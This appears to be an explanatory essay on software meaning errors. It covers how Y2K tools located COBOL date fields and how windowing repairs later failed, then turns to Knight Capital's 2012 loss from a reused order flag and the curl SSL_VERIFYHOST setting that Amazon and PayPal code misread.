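Reviewers could shorten the list by checking the size of each field. Gothard and Rodner note that a single-character field almost certainly holds no date. In the membership program, a reviewer who started with the broadest list and kept only fields of two or six digits would remove UPDATE-COUNT, MANDATE-NO and COUNTRY. That would leave seven candidates, five of them correct.

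A strict size rule would be riskier in other programs, because COBOL programmers also stored dates as text, as a year followed by the day of the year (five digits), and inside time stamps of up to 26 characters. The MC Press tool could use size to add candidates instead of ruling them out. If all the dates in a database had six digits, the user could ask for every six-digit field, whatever its name. On the membership program, this would find EXPIRY without any pattern for it, but it would also include PENALTY.

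The stored data provided evidence that didn't depend on names. If a six-digit field holds a year, month and day in that order, the middle two digits should be between 01 and 12 and the last two between 01 and 31. Only about 3.7% of six-digit numbers meet both conditions (12/100 × 31/100), so a column of unrelated numbers will usually fail within a few records. For example, an amount of 002500 in PENALTY shows that the field doesn't hold dates, because there is no month 25.

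CATEGORY is harder to rule out because any two digits could be a year. A real date field can also fail the test, since COBOL programmers often used impossible dates such as 999999 as special codes. The test also can't help with an empty file, because it needs data. MC Press Online concludes that searching names and scanning data both have weaknesses, and that the best tools do both.

### Following dates from field to field

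A program may store the same date in one field with a clear name and another with an unclear name. In COBOL, MOVE copies a value from one field to another. Gothard and Rodner describe a program that moves WS-DATE to WS-HOLD1, and later moves WS-HOLD1 to WS-HOLD2. A search for date-like names finds the first statement because it contains WS-DATE, but misses the second because neither field name in it suggests a date. A tool that follows the assignments can mark WS-HOLD1 as a date, and then WS-HOLD2.

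A search tool could find WS-FLD-7 if the membership program contains the statement `MOVE RENEWAL-YY TO WS-FLD-7` and the tool has already identified RENEWAL-YY as a year. The list would then include all six dates. If the data scan has already removed PENALTY, the only false hit left is CATEGORY, so six of the seven candidates are right.

Tools also used comparisons and arithmetic to find dates. A field that a program compares with a known date is probably a date too, and so is the result of adding days to a date or subtracting them. The variable TODAYS-365 from Michael's report doesn't match `*DATE*`, but a tool could find it because the program calculates it from TODAYS-DATE. Its name gives the wrong number of days, but that doesn't affect the search.

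The tools' general approach resembles Brooks's account of how people read programs. Van Deursen and colleagues describe a tool that first hypothesizes from a field's name that it holds a date, then checks how the program uses the field. Nearby numbers such as 28, 29 and 365 count as evidence. If the name is uninformative, the tool has no hypothesis to check unless a connection with another field provides one.

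False hits spread along assignments in the same way as dates. If CATEGORY is still on the list and the program copies it to a field called FEE-BAND, the tool will add FEE-BAND too. Users of Date Analyzer, a tool from the company SEEC, corrected the list from the name search by hand before the tool followed the assignments. They then repeated the process until the list stopped changing.

Fields with several uses cause a worse problem, because the errors can start from a correct hit. Suppose the membership program uses one field, TEMP, as a temporary store for whatever it needs to copy:

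```
MOVE RENEWAL-YY TO TEMP
MOVE TEMP TO WS-FLD-7

MOVE CATEGORY TO TEMP
MOVE TEMP TO FEE-BAND
```

A crude tool marks TEMP as a date because of the first line. If it also applies its rules backwards, so that anything copied into a date field must be a date, it will mark CATEGORY too. *Validating Year 2000 Compliance* reports that some tools had trouble with this kind of field and recommends that they stop treating the relationship as symmetrical. That change would keep CATEGORY off the list, but FEE-BAND would still be on it because its value comes from TEMP.

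To get FEE-BAND right as well, the tool has to account for the order of the statements. The year in TEMP reaches WS-FLD-7, but the third line overwrites it before the fourth line copies anything to FEE-BAND. Refine/2000, a tool from Reasoning Systems, used program slicing, which finds the parts of a program that a particular value can affect. *An application of compiler technology to the year 2000 problem* (1999) describes a tool set with the same aim, which checks each occurrence of a variable separately to see whether it holds a date.

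*Validating Year 2000 Compliance* gives a theoretical reason why even the best analysis of this kind has limits. It relies on the halting problem, the result that no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a faulty date calculation comes after code that might run forever. The calculation needs repairing only if the program can reach it, and no method can decide that in every case. A tool can still mark the calculation to be safe, so its list can be useful even though it can't be perfect. The paper acknowledges that a method might cover 99% of the cases that occur in practice.

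### Working out types from use

AnnoDomini, a commercial tool for COBOL that grew out of programming language research at the University of Copenhagen, extended the idea of following assignments to the whole program. It used type inference, which works out the kind of value a variable holds (its type), such as a number or a piece of text, from how the program uses it. COBOL has no types for dates, so AnnoDomini added them. A type could specify, for example, that a six-digit field begins with a two-digit year.

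*AnnoDomini* (Eidorff, Henglein and colleagues, 1999) describes a tool of the same name that works in three phases. First, the user marks some fields by hand with types that give the positions of any years in them, perhaps starting with the descriptions of the program's files. The tool could also do some of this automatically. Second, the tool extends these types to other fields. If the program copies one field to another, both should have the same type, and the tool reports an error if they already have different types. Third, the user chooses a safe format for each date, and the tool rewrites the code.

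Suppose the user marks RENEWAL-YY as a two-digit year and WS-FLD-7 as a plain number. The statement that copies one to the other then produces an error. The user may have marked WS-FLD-7 wrongly, or the program may have a real year-2000 fault. AnnoDomini suggests several corrections, such as changing a field's type or inserting a conversion between two-digit and four-digit years, and leaves the user to check the code and choose one.

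AnnoDomini also gave a warning wherever a program compared two values or did arithmetic and the tool couldn't determine whether they contained years. This improves on a name search, which leaves out any field whose name doesn't match. A calculation that used WS-FLD-7 would appear among the warnings even if that field had no connection with any marked field. But somebody had to read the warnings, and marking too few fields would presumably produce a great many of them. Eidorff and colleagues don't report how many dates the tool found or missed, so it's hard to say how well this worked in practice.

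There is some evidence on whether type inference groups the right fields. Van Deursen and Moonen (2001), in *An empirical study into COBOL type inferencing*, tested a similar method on a bank's 100,000-line mortgage system. The method could group fields even when their names were quite unhelpful. In one program, it gave N100, A00-FILLED and A00-MAX the same type because of how the code used them together. It left out N200, an unrelated field, even though such fields can have the same physical layout.

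The main danger was what Van Deursen and Moonen call pollution, where a type grows to include fields that don't belong together. In the same program, a field called NAME-PART receives both initials and first names, just as TEMP receives both years and categories. If every assignment meant that two fields had the same type, initials and first names would end up with the same type. Van Deursen and Moonen instead took an assignment to show only that the receiving field can hold everything the other field can. They inferred that two fields had the same type when the program compared them or used them together in arithmetic. With these rules, they found just one instance of pollution in the whole system.

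This is encouraging, but the study tested how well the method grouped fields in general, not whether it could find dates. The researchers also judged pollution against what a programmer would intuitively consider one type, which leaves room for disagreement. The method doesn't label the groups, so somebody still has to recognize at least one member as a date, usually from its name but sometimes from a telltale number or the layout of a record.

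### Recognizing a leap-year test

Some calculations are distinctive enough to identify a date without any help from its name. Van Deursen and colleagues give an example from a real COBOL program, which stored a year in a four-digit field called CONTRACT-SY. A search for YEAR misses it. A search for names ending in Y finds it but also flags SALARY. Translated into Python, where `%` gives the remainder after division, the important part of the code is:

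```
r1 = contract_sy % 4
r2 = contract_sy % 100
leap_year = (r1 == 0 and r2 != 0)
```

This code has a bug in its test for leap years. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that century years must also divide by 400. Dividing 1996 by 4 and by 100 leaves remainders of 0 and 96, so the program correctly treats it as a leap year. For 2000 both remainders are 0, so the program treats 2000 as having no 29 February. Widening two-digit years to four digits wouldn't have helped, since CONTRACT-SY already had four. A leap-year bug caused $1 million of damage at an aluminium smelter in New Zealand, where computers that couldn't handle the 366th day of 1996 all went down at once.

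If a program divides the same value by 4 and by 100, compares both remainders with zero and combines the results, it's almost certainly testing for a leap year. One of these divisions alone isn't enough to identify a year, because a program might divide by 4 to turn an annual payment into a quarterly one, or by 100 to calculate a percentage.

Van Deursen and colleagues described such calculations in plans, which list the operations that must be present and how they must fit together, for example that both divisions use the same value. Matching doesn't depend on the names, so the plan would still match if the field were called WS-FLD-7. A match also shows that the field holds a year, so the field could then be a starting point for following assignments.

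The researchers examined several hundred thousand lines of COBOL and found 15 different leap-year calculations, which they sorted into six categories. Only one category used the complete rule. The simplest rule, that every fourth year is a leap year, happens to work until 2100. Programmers who knew that century years are normally not leap years, but not that those divisible by 400 are, got 2000 wrong. Some tested for 2000 specifically to exclude it. *Validating Year 2000 Compliance* suggests this was probably an attempt to be careful by somebody who knew only half the rule.

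Even this method sometimes needed names. Division by 4 is weak evidence, so the plan for the crudest rule requires that the field already be identified as a year. The same is true of code that only compares a field with 92 and 96. In both cases, a person or an earlier date search had to mark the field first, and the earlier search often relied on names.

The number of plans also grew. In *Program Plan Recognition For Year 2000 Tools*, the first version of the research, van Deursen, Woods and Quilici (1997) thought that 5 to 10 plans might cover the 15 calculations. The later version has about 50, because it includes tests for years that aren't leap years and many alternative ways to write each rule. The researchers consider 50 manageable, and the plans cover every variation they had seen. But they designed the plans after looking at those variations, so this doesn't show how many leap-year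 calculations the plans would find in other companies' code.

The researchers measured speed on C programs they had constructed, because their software could only read C. The programs ranged from 100 to 10,000 lines, with one leap-year test planted in every 100 lines. The number of checks grew in proportion to program length, at about 1.7 per line, and searching 10,000 lines took roughly 30 seconds on a workstation of the time. At that rate, searching a million lines for 50 plans would take about 42 hours, or less if the searches ran in parallel. This is slow but feasible for a project that lasted months. Because the researchers planted the tests themselves, the experiment doesn't show how accurate the method would be on real COBOL.

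People still had to write the plans, and could only do so for calculations they had thought of or seen. One program in the collection checked whether the current or previous year was a leap year by looking for a remainder of 0 or 1. Van Deursen and colleagues expected the ordinary plans to catch the familiar half of this calculation and draw a programmer's attention to that code. The programmer would then have to work out what the rest was for.

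## Two-digit years after the repair

Once programmers had found a date with a two-digit year, they had to choose how to repair it. IBM's *Millennium Language Extensions Guide* (1999), a manual for the company's COBOL products, gives the example of a video rental program that fines members who return a tape after its due date. The program stores both dates as six digits with the year first. Suppose a tape is due on 2 January 2000 (000102) and the member returns it on 31 December 1999 (991231). The second number is larger, so the program charges a fine as if the tape were almost 100 years late.

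Field expansion, or widening the years to four digits, makes the century part of the data, as in 20000102 and 19991231. But the files, the databases and all the programs that share the field have to change together. Windowing leaves the stored digits alone, and each program applies this rule, where p is the cut-off year:

year = 1900 + yy, if yy is at least p

year = 2000 + yy, otherwise

With a cut-off of 50, 99 becomes 1999 and 00 becomes 2000, so the tape is early and there is no fine. The program reads every two-digit year as a year between 1950 and 2049. IBM suggests windowing for organisations with many programs and very little time, because it needs few changes to the code, but calls it a short-term solution.

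Before the repair, a programmer who saw a field called YY could assume it meant 19YY. The repair made the field's meaning depend on a number stored somewhere else.

### Two programs that disagree about 35

Suppose two programs read the same file and both call the field YY. One has a cut-off of 20 and the other a cut-off of 50.

| Stored value | Cut-off 20 | Cut-off 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 05 | 2005 | 2005 |
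| 35 | 1935 | 2035 |
| 72 | 1972 | 1972 |

The programs interpret every value from 20 to 49 differently, and the other 70 the same way. The value 35 probably means 1935 in a field for a customer's year of birth, but 2035 is more likely if the field holds the year a mortgage ends. The name YY only suggests a two-digit year, and 35 is valid in both programs, so neither the name nor the data shows the cut-off.

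Testing can easily miss the problem, because both programs handle the years from 1998 to 2002 correctly, and a tester would probably try those years first. *Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, warns that two systems repaired by windowing can each pass their own tests and still be incompatible.

This could happen even within one company's products. Language Environment, a set of IBM routines that programs could call, used a default window that started 80 years before the current year. The default window for COBOL's own date functions started 49 years before it. In 1999, the windows were therefore 1919–2018 and 1950–2049, so Language Environment read 35 as 1935 and COBOL's functions read it as 2035. Programmers could change the Language Environment window, and IBM gives sample code for making the two match.

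Both windows slide forward each year, so a stored two-digit year can change meaning even though nobody has edited the data or the program. With a window that starts 49 years before the current year, a stored 50 means 1950 during 1999 and 2050 from 1 January 2000.

Programmers could also disagree about the cut-off year. A sample program in the IBM manual sets a window starting in 1950, so 50 should mean 1950. But the same program contains a hand-written test that puts a year in the 1900s only if it is greater than 50, which makes 50 mean 2050. The test applies to the current date, so the mismatch is harmless until 2050.

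### Recording the cut-off

Tools could record the missing information outside the name. IBM added a clause to COBOL that declares a field to be a date:

```
05 Date-Due-Back  PIC X(6)  DATE FORMAT YYXXXX.
```

YY marks the two-digit year and each X stands for another character. The compiler, which translates the code for the computer, adds the century whenever the program compares this field with another date. The programmer sets the cut-off once for the whole program, outside this line, with an option such as YEARWINDOW(1950). Two programs can therefore contain the same declaration, but one reads 35 as 1935 and the other as 2035.

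Micro Focus' *Fixing Date Problems* describes a tool that let users set a separate window for each date field. The user gave each field a "year type", which specified the date's layout, how the program stored it, and a 100-year window such as 1960–2059. The tool came with over 130 of these types, and users could add more. A birth year and a mortgage's end year could therefore have different windows in the same program. But the tool kept the types in its own worksheet, so a later programmer reading the repaired code might find only a test of whether the year was greater than 60, with no explanation.

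Declaring the fields still left the dates that programmers had written directly into the code. IBM gives an example with a window of 1950–2049 and a field, Date-Due, that contains 051220, or 20 December 2005. The program then makes this comparison:

```
IF Date-Due = 051220
```

The result is false, even though the digits are identical, because the compiler treats the field as a date in 2005 but treats a bare number in the code as a date in the 1900s. It does this because an old program might check whether somebody was born before 450101, and the programmer would have meant 1945, not 2045. Programmers who knew about the rule could avoid the problem by marking the number as a date too.

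### Dates that mean something else

Programmers used impossible dates, such as 999999 or 000000, as special codes for things like "no date" or "end of file". Micro Focus' *Year 2000 Problems and Solutions* notes that these codes may become a problem if a repair treats them as dates, though they aren't a problem in themselves.

Suppose a magazine gives its permanent subscribers an expiry date of 999999. On 4 January 2000, a program with ordinary windowing expands that to 19999999, which is smaller than 20000104, and cancels the subscriptions. IBM offered an option for its mainframe compilers that recognized a row of nines and expanded it to 99999999 instead, so these subscriptions would never expire.

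Zeros could fail in a similar way. IBM describes a file of orders in which a date of zero marks a record of a customer's totals. After windowing, the zero in the field becomes the year 2000, while the zero in the program's test becomes 1900. The two no longer match, so the program would presumably treat the totals as another order.

A two-digit field containing 99 is harder to interpret, because 99 is also a real year. IBM's option therefore doesn't treat 99 as special in a field that holds only a year. The date 9 September 1999 would match a special value of 9999 only if the program left out the zeros, since a six-digit field would normally store it as 990909 or 090999. Some people worried about that date because 9/9/99 looks like a row of nines.

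### Errors in repaired code

Several organisations checked their programs again after repairing them. The US Social Security Administration had recognized the problem in 1989 and was a leader among federal agencies. Even so, an automated check found 1,565 date-field errors in 283 applications it had already repaired, according to *Social Security Administration* (1999), testimony by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The applications had about 40 million lines of code, so the check found roughly 4 errors per 100,000 lines.

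North Carolina hired outside firms to check its most important systems. Of the 102 applications the firms scanned or tested, 74 were ready, 19 needed minor changes and 9 were not ready, according to the North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *Year 2000 Independent Verification and Validation Report on Mission Critical Computer Applications* (1999). An application counted as not ready if it had even one error with a serious effect, such as interrupting the department's work or corrupting important data.

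One of the state's court systems had 119 errors in 351,013 lines, or about 34 per 100,000. All but three were mainly cosmetic, affecting, for example, how a date looked on a report. In the other three, the program copied a field called YY into one called CCYY, where CC stands for the century. This could cut off search results that ran to more than one page. The field names were accurate, so a reader who noticed them could have spotted the mistake.

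The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because the checks used different tools and may have counted different things as errors. Both rates also leave out any errors the tools missed. Still, they are more useful than the forecasts from the time. CFO's *Testing the Code* (1999) cites a prediction by the advisory firm GartnerGroup that 10 to 100 errors per 100,000 lines would remain after repair. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1999) reports a much higher estimate from Capers Jones, the chairman of a software research company, of at least one defect for every 144 lines of repaired COBOL. However, most of these defects were faulty changes other than century errors.

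An audit of Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) systems found errors in support software, such as tools for aligning screens, but none in the operational code, according to Route Fifty's *FAA and GSA do some final date code testing* (1999).

### What failed on 1 January 2000

A year-2000 repair caused one of the most serious failures that the US government reported. A ground station could not process data from an intelligence satellite for several hours, and staff then used a manual workaround until the system was fully working again on 3 January. The Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) explains that engineers had tested each part of the fix separately, but never all together, because that would have meant shutting the system down. Two of the parts were incompatible. A spokesman said the effect on intelligence was insignificant, though some data was lost.

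Willemssen (2000), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, testimony to Congress, lists many other problems:

- Credit card companies found over 470,000 duplicate charges. More than 7,000 small businesses had failed to upgrade their payment software, although the vendor said it had warned them in February 1999.
- Warning systems for dangerous winds failed at eight US sites, for up to 2 hours and 12 minutes.
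- A weather display system for pilots' briefing stations jumped to 2010 and rejected new data from the National Weather Service.
- At the Oak Ridge nuclear facility, one piece of software began producing file labels with four-digit years, but the software that transferred the files expected two digits.

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, received claims dated 1900 or 2099. One contractor received about 11,000 of them in two weeks and corrected the dates itself. Officials told it to stop because they didn't want anyone to change a claim without the agreement of the hospital or doctor who had sent it. The contractor was guessing what the sender had meant, even if the right date seemed obvious.

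### Whether the repairs were necessary

Most of these problems were minor or quickly fixed, and people soon disagreed about why. On New Year's Day, UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) quoted John Koskinen, who led the US government's year-2000 council, as saying that telecommunications and financial systems "would simply have not functioned" without the work. Willemssen also concluded that the government's efforts had succeeded. Agencies had reported that 99% of their critical systems were ready by October 1999, up from 19% in August 1997.

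StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000) called the year-2000 problem "a bust", though it said the hype might have gotten programmers to fix things.

A quiet January fits both views, so the best evidence that repairs were needed comes from systems that nobody had repaired. The duplicate card charges suggest that repairs mattered, because they came from businesses that hadn't installed an available upgrade. Guam didn't replace its faulty systems for food stamps, Medicaid and several other programmes in time, so it had to process them by hand. A power station in Kazakhstan also switched to manual control, with 250 devices to manage in each power unit.

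However, food stamps and electricity didn't stop in those places, which supports the sceptics' view that a computer failure needn't become a disaster. But these were isolated cases, and the unusual danger, as Thomas (2017) points out in a retrospective, was that very many systems could fail at once. Clerks in Guam could manage by hand while banks and telephones still worked, but that is little evidence of what would have happened if those had failed too.

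The records are also incomplete. US companies didn't have to report every fault, and much of the information from other countries was self-reported. The evidence makes it hard to believe that the repairs were pointless, but it can't show that the worst predictions would have come true without them.

### When the window ran out in 2020

Programs with a fixed window had to be changed again before the window ended. IBM had described this problem in its 1999 manual. If the window is 1920–2019, a program can't safely store the year 2020 as two digits, because it would save 20 and later read it back as 1920.

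This window seems to have been common. *The Y2K bug is taking down computers now*, a forum post quoting the magazine *New Scientist*, explains that programmers chose 1920 to 2020 because the midpoint was 1970, the year from which many systems count time. O'Gara (2020) quotes the same article's estimate that 80% of the computers fixed in 1999 used windowing, but gives no origin for the figure. The article also describes the window as treating 00 to 20 as years in the 2000s. Taken literally, that would have kept programs working until the end of 2020, so a program that failed on 1 January 2020 because of its window must have read 20 as 1920.

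Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) repeats two examples from *New Scientist*. The wrestling game WWE 2K20 stopped working at midnight on 1 January 2020, and its developers released a fix within a day. Splunk, which companies use to look for errors in their computer systems, had a similar fault, but its makers found it in November 2019 and sent out a fix. Its customers included 92 of the 100 largest US companies.

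Neither fault can have been left over from a 1999 repair to the same product. The game was new, and *The Millennium Bug*, a Physics Forums post about what appears to be the Splunk fault, notes that the product dated from after 2000. The post suggests that older code may have been reused. If so, the programmers who reused it may never have known that it had a cut-off.

The best-known case is also uncertain. New York's parking meters stopped accepting cards on 2 January 2020. Ducklin, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, quotes the city's explanation that the payment software "was configured to end on January 1, 2020" and that the manufacturer had never changed the date. This could mean that a window expired, or equally that someone deliberately set an end date for some other reason and then forgot it. Ducklin adds that a century error should have appeared on New Year's Day, not a day later,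 although a fault on a public holiday could have gone unnoticed until the next morning.

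## An order flag and a certificate option that kept old meanings

Two programs with different cut-off years can read the same stored 35 as different years. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after its servers similarly interpreted the same marker on customers' orders in different ways. That year, researchers also found that programmers at Amazon and PayPal had misread a setting in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, and turned off a security check they meant to turn on. Neither case involved AI.

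### Knight Capital's reused flag

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

A program called SMARS filled each of Knight's customer orders (the parent order) by sending one or more child orders to the exchanges, depending on how many shares were available. SMARS contained a routine called Power Peg, which ran if a flag on the order was set to "yes". Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and each child order bought 100, Power Peg would stop after ten child orders.

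The failure took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS so that another application could use it. This broke Power Peg's count, but nobody noticed because nobody retested Power Peg.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on 1 August. The new code used Power Peg's old flag, and Knight planned to delete Power Peg at the same time.
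4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
5. On 1 August, orders for the new scheme reached all eight servers with the flag set to "yes".

In simplified form, with invented names, the servers had this code:

```
# Seven servers
if order.flag == "yes":
    retail_liquidity(order)

# The eighth server
if order.flag == "yes":
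    power_peg(order)
```

Seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because its count no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to over 4 million trades, or almost 19,000 for each order. The trades involved more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

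The next day, Knight Capital Group (2012) put the loss at about $440 million, somewhat below the SEC's later figure. The firm survived by raising $400 million from investors. In return, the investors received stock convertible into 73% of the company, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012).

### How much the flag contributed

While SMARS was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so Power Peg began running on those servers too. Restoring the previous version, often a sensible response to a failed update, made things worse here because Knight kept sending orders that used the flag's new meaning.

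The flag alone would have done no harm, however. Nobody can rerun that morning, but the way the code worked suggests what would have happened if Knight had done one thing differently:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A new flag for the new code | The eighth server would have had no reason to start Power Peg |
| New code on all eight servers | There would have been no Power Peg to start |
| Deleting Power Peg in 2003 | The eighth server would have had no old routine to run |
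| A working count of shares | Power Peg would have started, but stopped when each order was full |
| An automatic halt for excess orders | The extra trading would have started, but ended much sooner |

The wrong routine started because of the reused flag and the missed server, but the size of the loss has more to do with the broken count and the missing controls. For example, Knight had a $2 million limit on its account for trades that it couldn't match to a customer's order, but nothing connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

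The SEC's case was about these controls and the lack of procedures for installing code. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The rule requires brokers to control the risks of trading, so we'd expect the order to focus on controls and mention the reuse of the flag only briefly. That emphasis doesn't show which causes mattered most.

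Knight also missed a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". They concerned a separate group of orders, which customers had marked for trading before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC thinks monitoring these messages could have prevented the failure. That may be right, but the wording could have reassured someone who knew Knight had retired Power Peg years earlier, even though it was surprising that an order in 2012 had anything to do with Power Peg.

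Other software projects have a rule against this kind of reuse. Protocol Buffers, a format that programs use to exchange data, identifies each field in a message by a number. Its *Proto Best Practices* advises programmers never to reuse a number, even if they think nobody uses the field, because another server may still have old code. It adds that the two sides of a connection never update at exactly the same time, and that one may go back to an earlier version. Both happened at Knight. When programmers delete a field, they should reserve its number so that nobody reuses it by accident.

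Knight could have retired its flag in the same way. The SEC doesn't explain why Knight didn't. Perhaps a new flag would have required changes to other systems.

### Why "true" turned off a security check

When a program makes a secure connection to a site such as paypal.com, the site's server presents a certificate to prove its identity. The program should check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that the name on it matches the site. An attacker who controls a café's Wi-Fi could redirect the connection to their own server. They can't easily get a trusted certificate for paypal.com, but they can get one for a website they own. A program that doesn't check the name would accept that certificate and send the attacker the customer's payment details.

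Many programs leave these checks to curl's library, libcurl. The option CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER turns the check of the issuing authority on or off. CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST controls the name check, and in 2012 it had three values:

| Value | What the certificate had to contain |
|---|---|
| 0 | No particular name |
| 1 | A name, but any name would do |
| 2 | The name of the site that the program had asked for |

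Amazon's payment library for PHP, a language that many websites use, set the options like this:

```
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER, true);
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
```

The first line is correct. In the second, PHP converts `true` to 1, which made curl accept a certificate issued for any name. The default was 2, so deleting the second line would have fixed the program.

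The option's name is accurate, since it controls whether curl verifies the host. Programmers make the mistake by generalizing wrongly from similar options. VERIFYPEER takes a yes or no, VERIFYHOST looks just like it, and programmers are used to treating 1 and `true` as the same. They err in one direction, by assuming they have the protection that the name suggests. PHP converted `true` to 1 without warning. The PHP developer ircmaxell (2012) warned in a bug report, *Curl silently accepts boolean true for SSL_VERIFYHOST*, that such security problems are very hard to find by reading code.

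Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, pointed out that libcurl has no true-or-false options, and that the options that look true-or-false, including VERIFYPEER, take whole numbers. His correction is fair, but it doesn't make the mistake less likely, because 1 was the right number for VERIFYPEER and the wrong one for VERIFYHOST.

### What researchers found in real products

In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested how programs other than web browsers check certificates. They redirected each program's connection to their own server, which presented three certificates in turn. Two were self-signed, meaning no authority had issued them, and one of these had the correct name. The third was a genuine certificate for a different site, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us.

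Only the third certificate exposes the VERIFYHOST mistake. Amazon's code would have rejected the self-signed certificates because it had turned VERIFYPEER on. A programmer who tested the code with only a self-signed certificate would have seen curl refuse the connection and might have concluded that both checks worked.

The researchers found the mistake in several payment products:

- Online shops used Amazon's library to send customers' payment details to Amazon. A related tool, which shops used to confirm that a message about a payment really came from Amazon, had a very similar fault. This could have let somebody shop without paying.
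- An early version of PayPal Payments Standard set both options to `FALSE`. In April 2012, PayPal released a version that set both to `TRUE`. This was a partial improvement, because the new version checked who had issued the certificate, but it still accepted one for the wrong site.
- PayPal Invoicing had a function that asked whether to trust every connection and set both options to the opposite of the answer. A programmer who answered "no" therefore got `true` for both, and no proper name check.

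INCIBE's *CVE-2012-5782* (2012), the public vulnerability record for Amazon's library, rates the problem as medium severity. Georgiev and colleagues tested whether attacks would work, not whether anyone had carried them out, so there is no loss to compare with Knight's.

It's also unclear how common the mistake was. Georgiev and colleagues write that developers often set VERIFYHOST to `TRUE`, but their examples come from just two companies. Ghedini (2012), replying on curl's mailing list, searched two of the shopping-cart programs that the paper names. ZenCart's plugins set the option to 2, and osCommerce didn't set it at all. This is consistent with the paper, which had described ZenCart's PayPal code as setting VERIFYHOST to 2 while turning VERIFYPEER off. Many of the insecure programs in the study had other faults. Some used libraries that never checked names, and in others the developers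 had deliberately turned the checks off.

The same mistake seems to have spread beyond Amazon and PayPal to PHP itself. An experimental PHP feature had its own setting for verifying the host, and Charron (2012) noted in a message to PHP's developers that this setting gave curl the value 1.

The study also found that the programmers of Lynx, a text-based browser, had misread a different number, the return value of a function that checks certificates. Lynx looked for certificate errors only if this value was negative. For some errors, including self-signed certificates, the function returned 0 and recorded the problem elsewhere, so Lynx never reached the code that would have reported them.

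### How curl changed the option

Georgiev and colleagues called curl's interface "almost perversely bad". Stenberg was annoyed that they hadn't reported the problem to him first. In his 2012 blog post *libcurl claimed to be dangerous*, he wrote that the option had worked this way for over ten years without objection, and that curl avoided changes that would break existing programs.

But curl's developers had known for years that the value 1 was of little use. In 2005, a user, Bryan Henderson, noticed that it did almost the same thing as 0, contrary to the manual. Stenberg (2005) agreed and suggested that curl stop supporting it. Henderson reported the mismatch with the manual but didn't object to the design, so the blog post isn't exactly wrong. Still, removing the value then would have prevented the later mistakes, or at least made them visible.

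Stenberg (2012) decided against the simplest repair, making 1 mean the same as 2, because programs often run on several versions of curl. A programmer could write `true` and test the program successfully on a new version, but the same program would skip the name check on any computer with an older version. Much the same thing happened at Knight, where the meaning of "yes" depended on which server received the order.

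Stenberg therefore made curl return an error for 1. Programmers had to write 2, which was safe on both old and new versions. If a program ignored the error, curl kept the existing setting, normally the default of 2. The curl manual records how the value changed:

| curl version | What 1 does |
|---|---|
| 7.28.0 and earlier | Works as a debugging option, without a proper name check |
| 7.28.1 to 7.65.3 | Causes an error and leaves the setting unchanged |
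| 7.66.0 and later | Does the same as 2 |

Version 7.28.1 came out on 20 November 2012, less than a month after Stenberg learned of the paper. The change caused new bugs in PHP programs that had used `true`. Charron proposed that PHP replace `true` or 1 with 2 when running on the new version of curl, and show the programmer a notice.

curl (2019) finally adopted the simple repair and gave 1 and 2 the same meaning. A program that uses 1 would still be insecure on a version from before November 2012, but after nearly seven years there were presumably far fewer of those in use.

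The old distinction caused confusion again in 2025. Jicea (2025), who maintained a program that used libcurl, set the option to the recommended value of 2 and got a message that curl had "treated" this "unsupported" value as 1. The name check still worked, since the two values now meant the same thing. But anyone who remembered the 2012 problem would have read the message as a warning that the check was off. Stenberg (2025) wrote a fix the same day.

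### Checks that would have caught each mistake

At Knight, two versions of a program gave the same order flag different meanings, and each server followed its own code exactly. Programmers who used curl assumed that its certificate option meant something it didn't. A check that works well for one of these problems can therefore be useless for the other.

| Check | Knight's flag | curl's option |
|---|---|---|
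| Reading the new code | Would probably miss it, because the new code was correct | Would probably miss it without the manual |
| An ordinary test | Would miss it on an updated server | Would miss it, because the real site has the right certificate |
| Comparing the code on every server | Would catch it | Would miss it if every copy had the same mistake |
| Rejecting values of the wrong type | Would miss it, because "yes" was valid in both versions | Would catch `true` |
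| A test designed to expose the fault | A flagged order on each server, in a test market | A genuine certificate for the wrong site |

The SEC thinks a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's failure. Comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it would have revealed the problem almost immediately, whatever the cause, though it wouldn't have prevented the failure. Working for any cause matters because people have to suspect a particular fault before they can design a test for it, and nobody at Knight seems to have been thinking about Power Peg's count in 2012.

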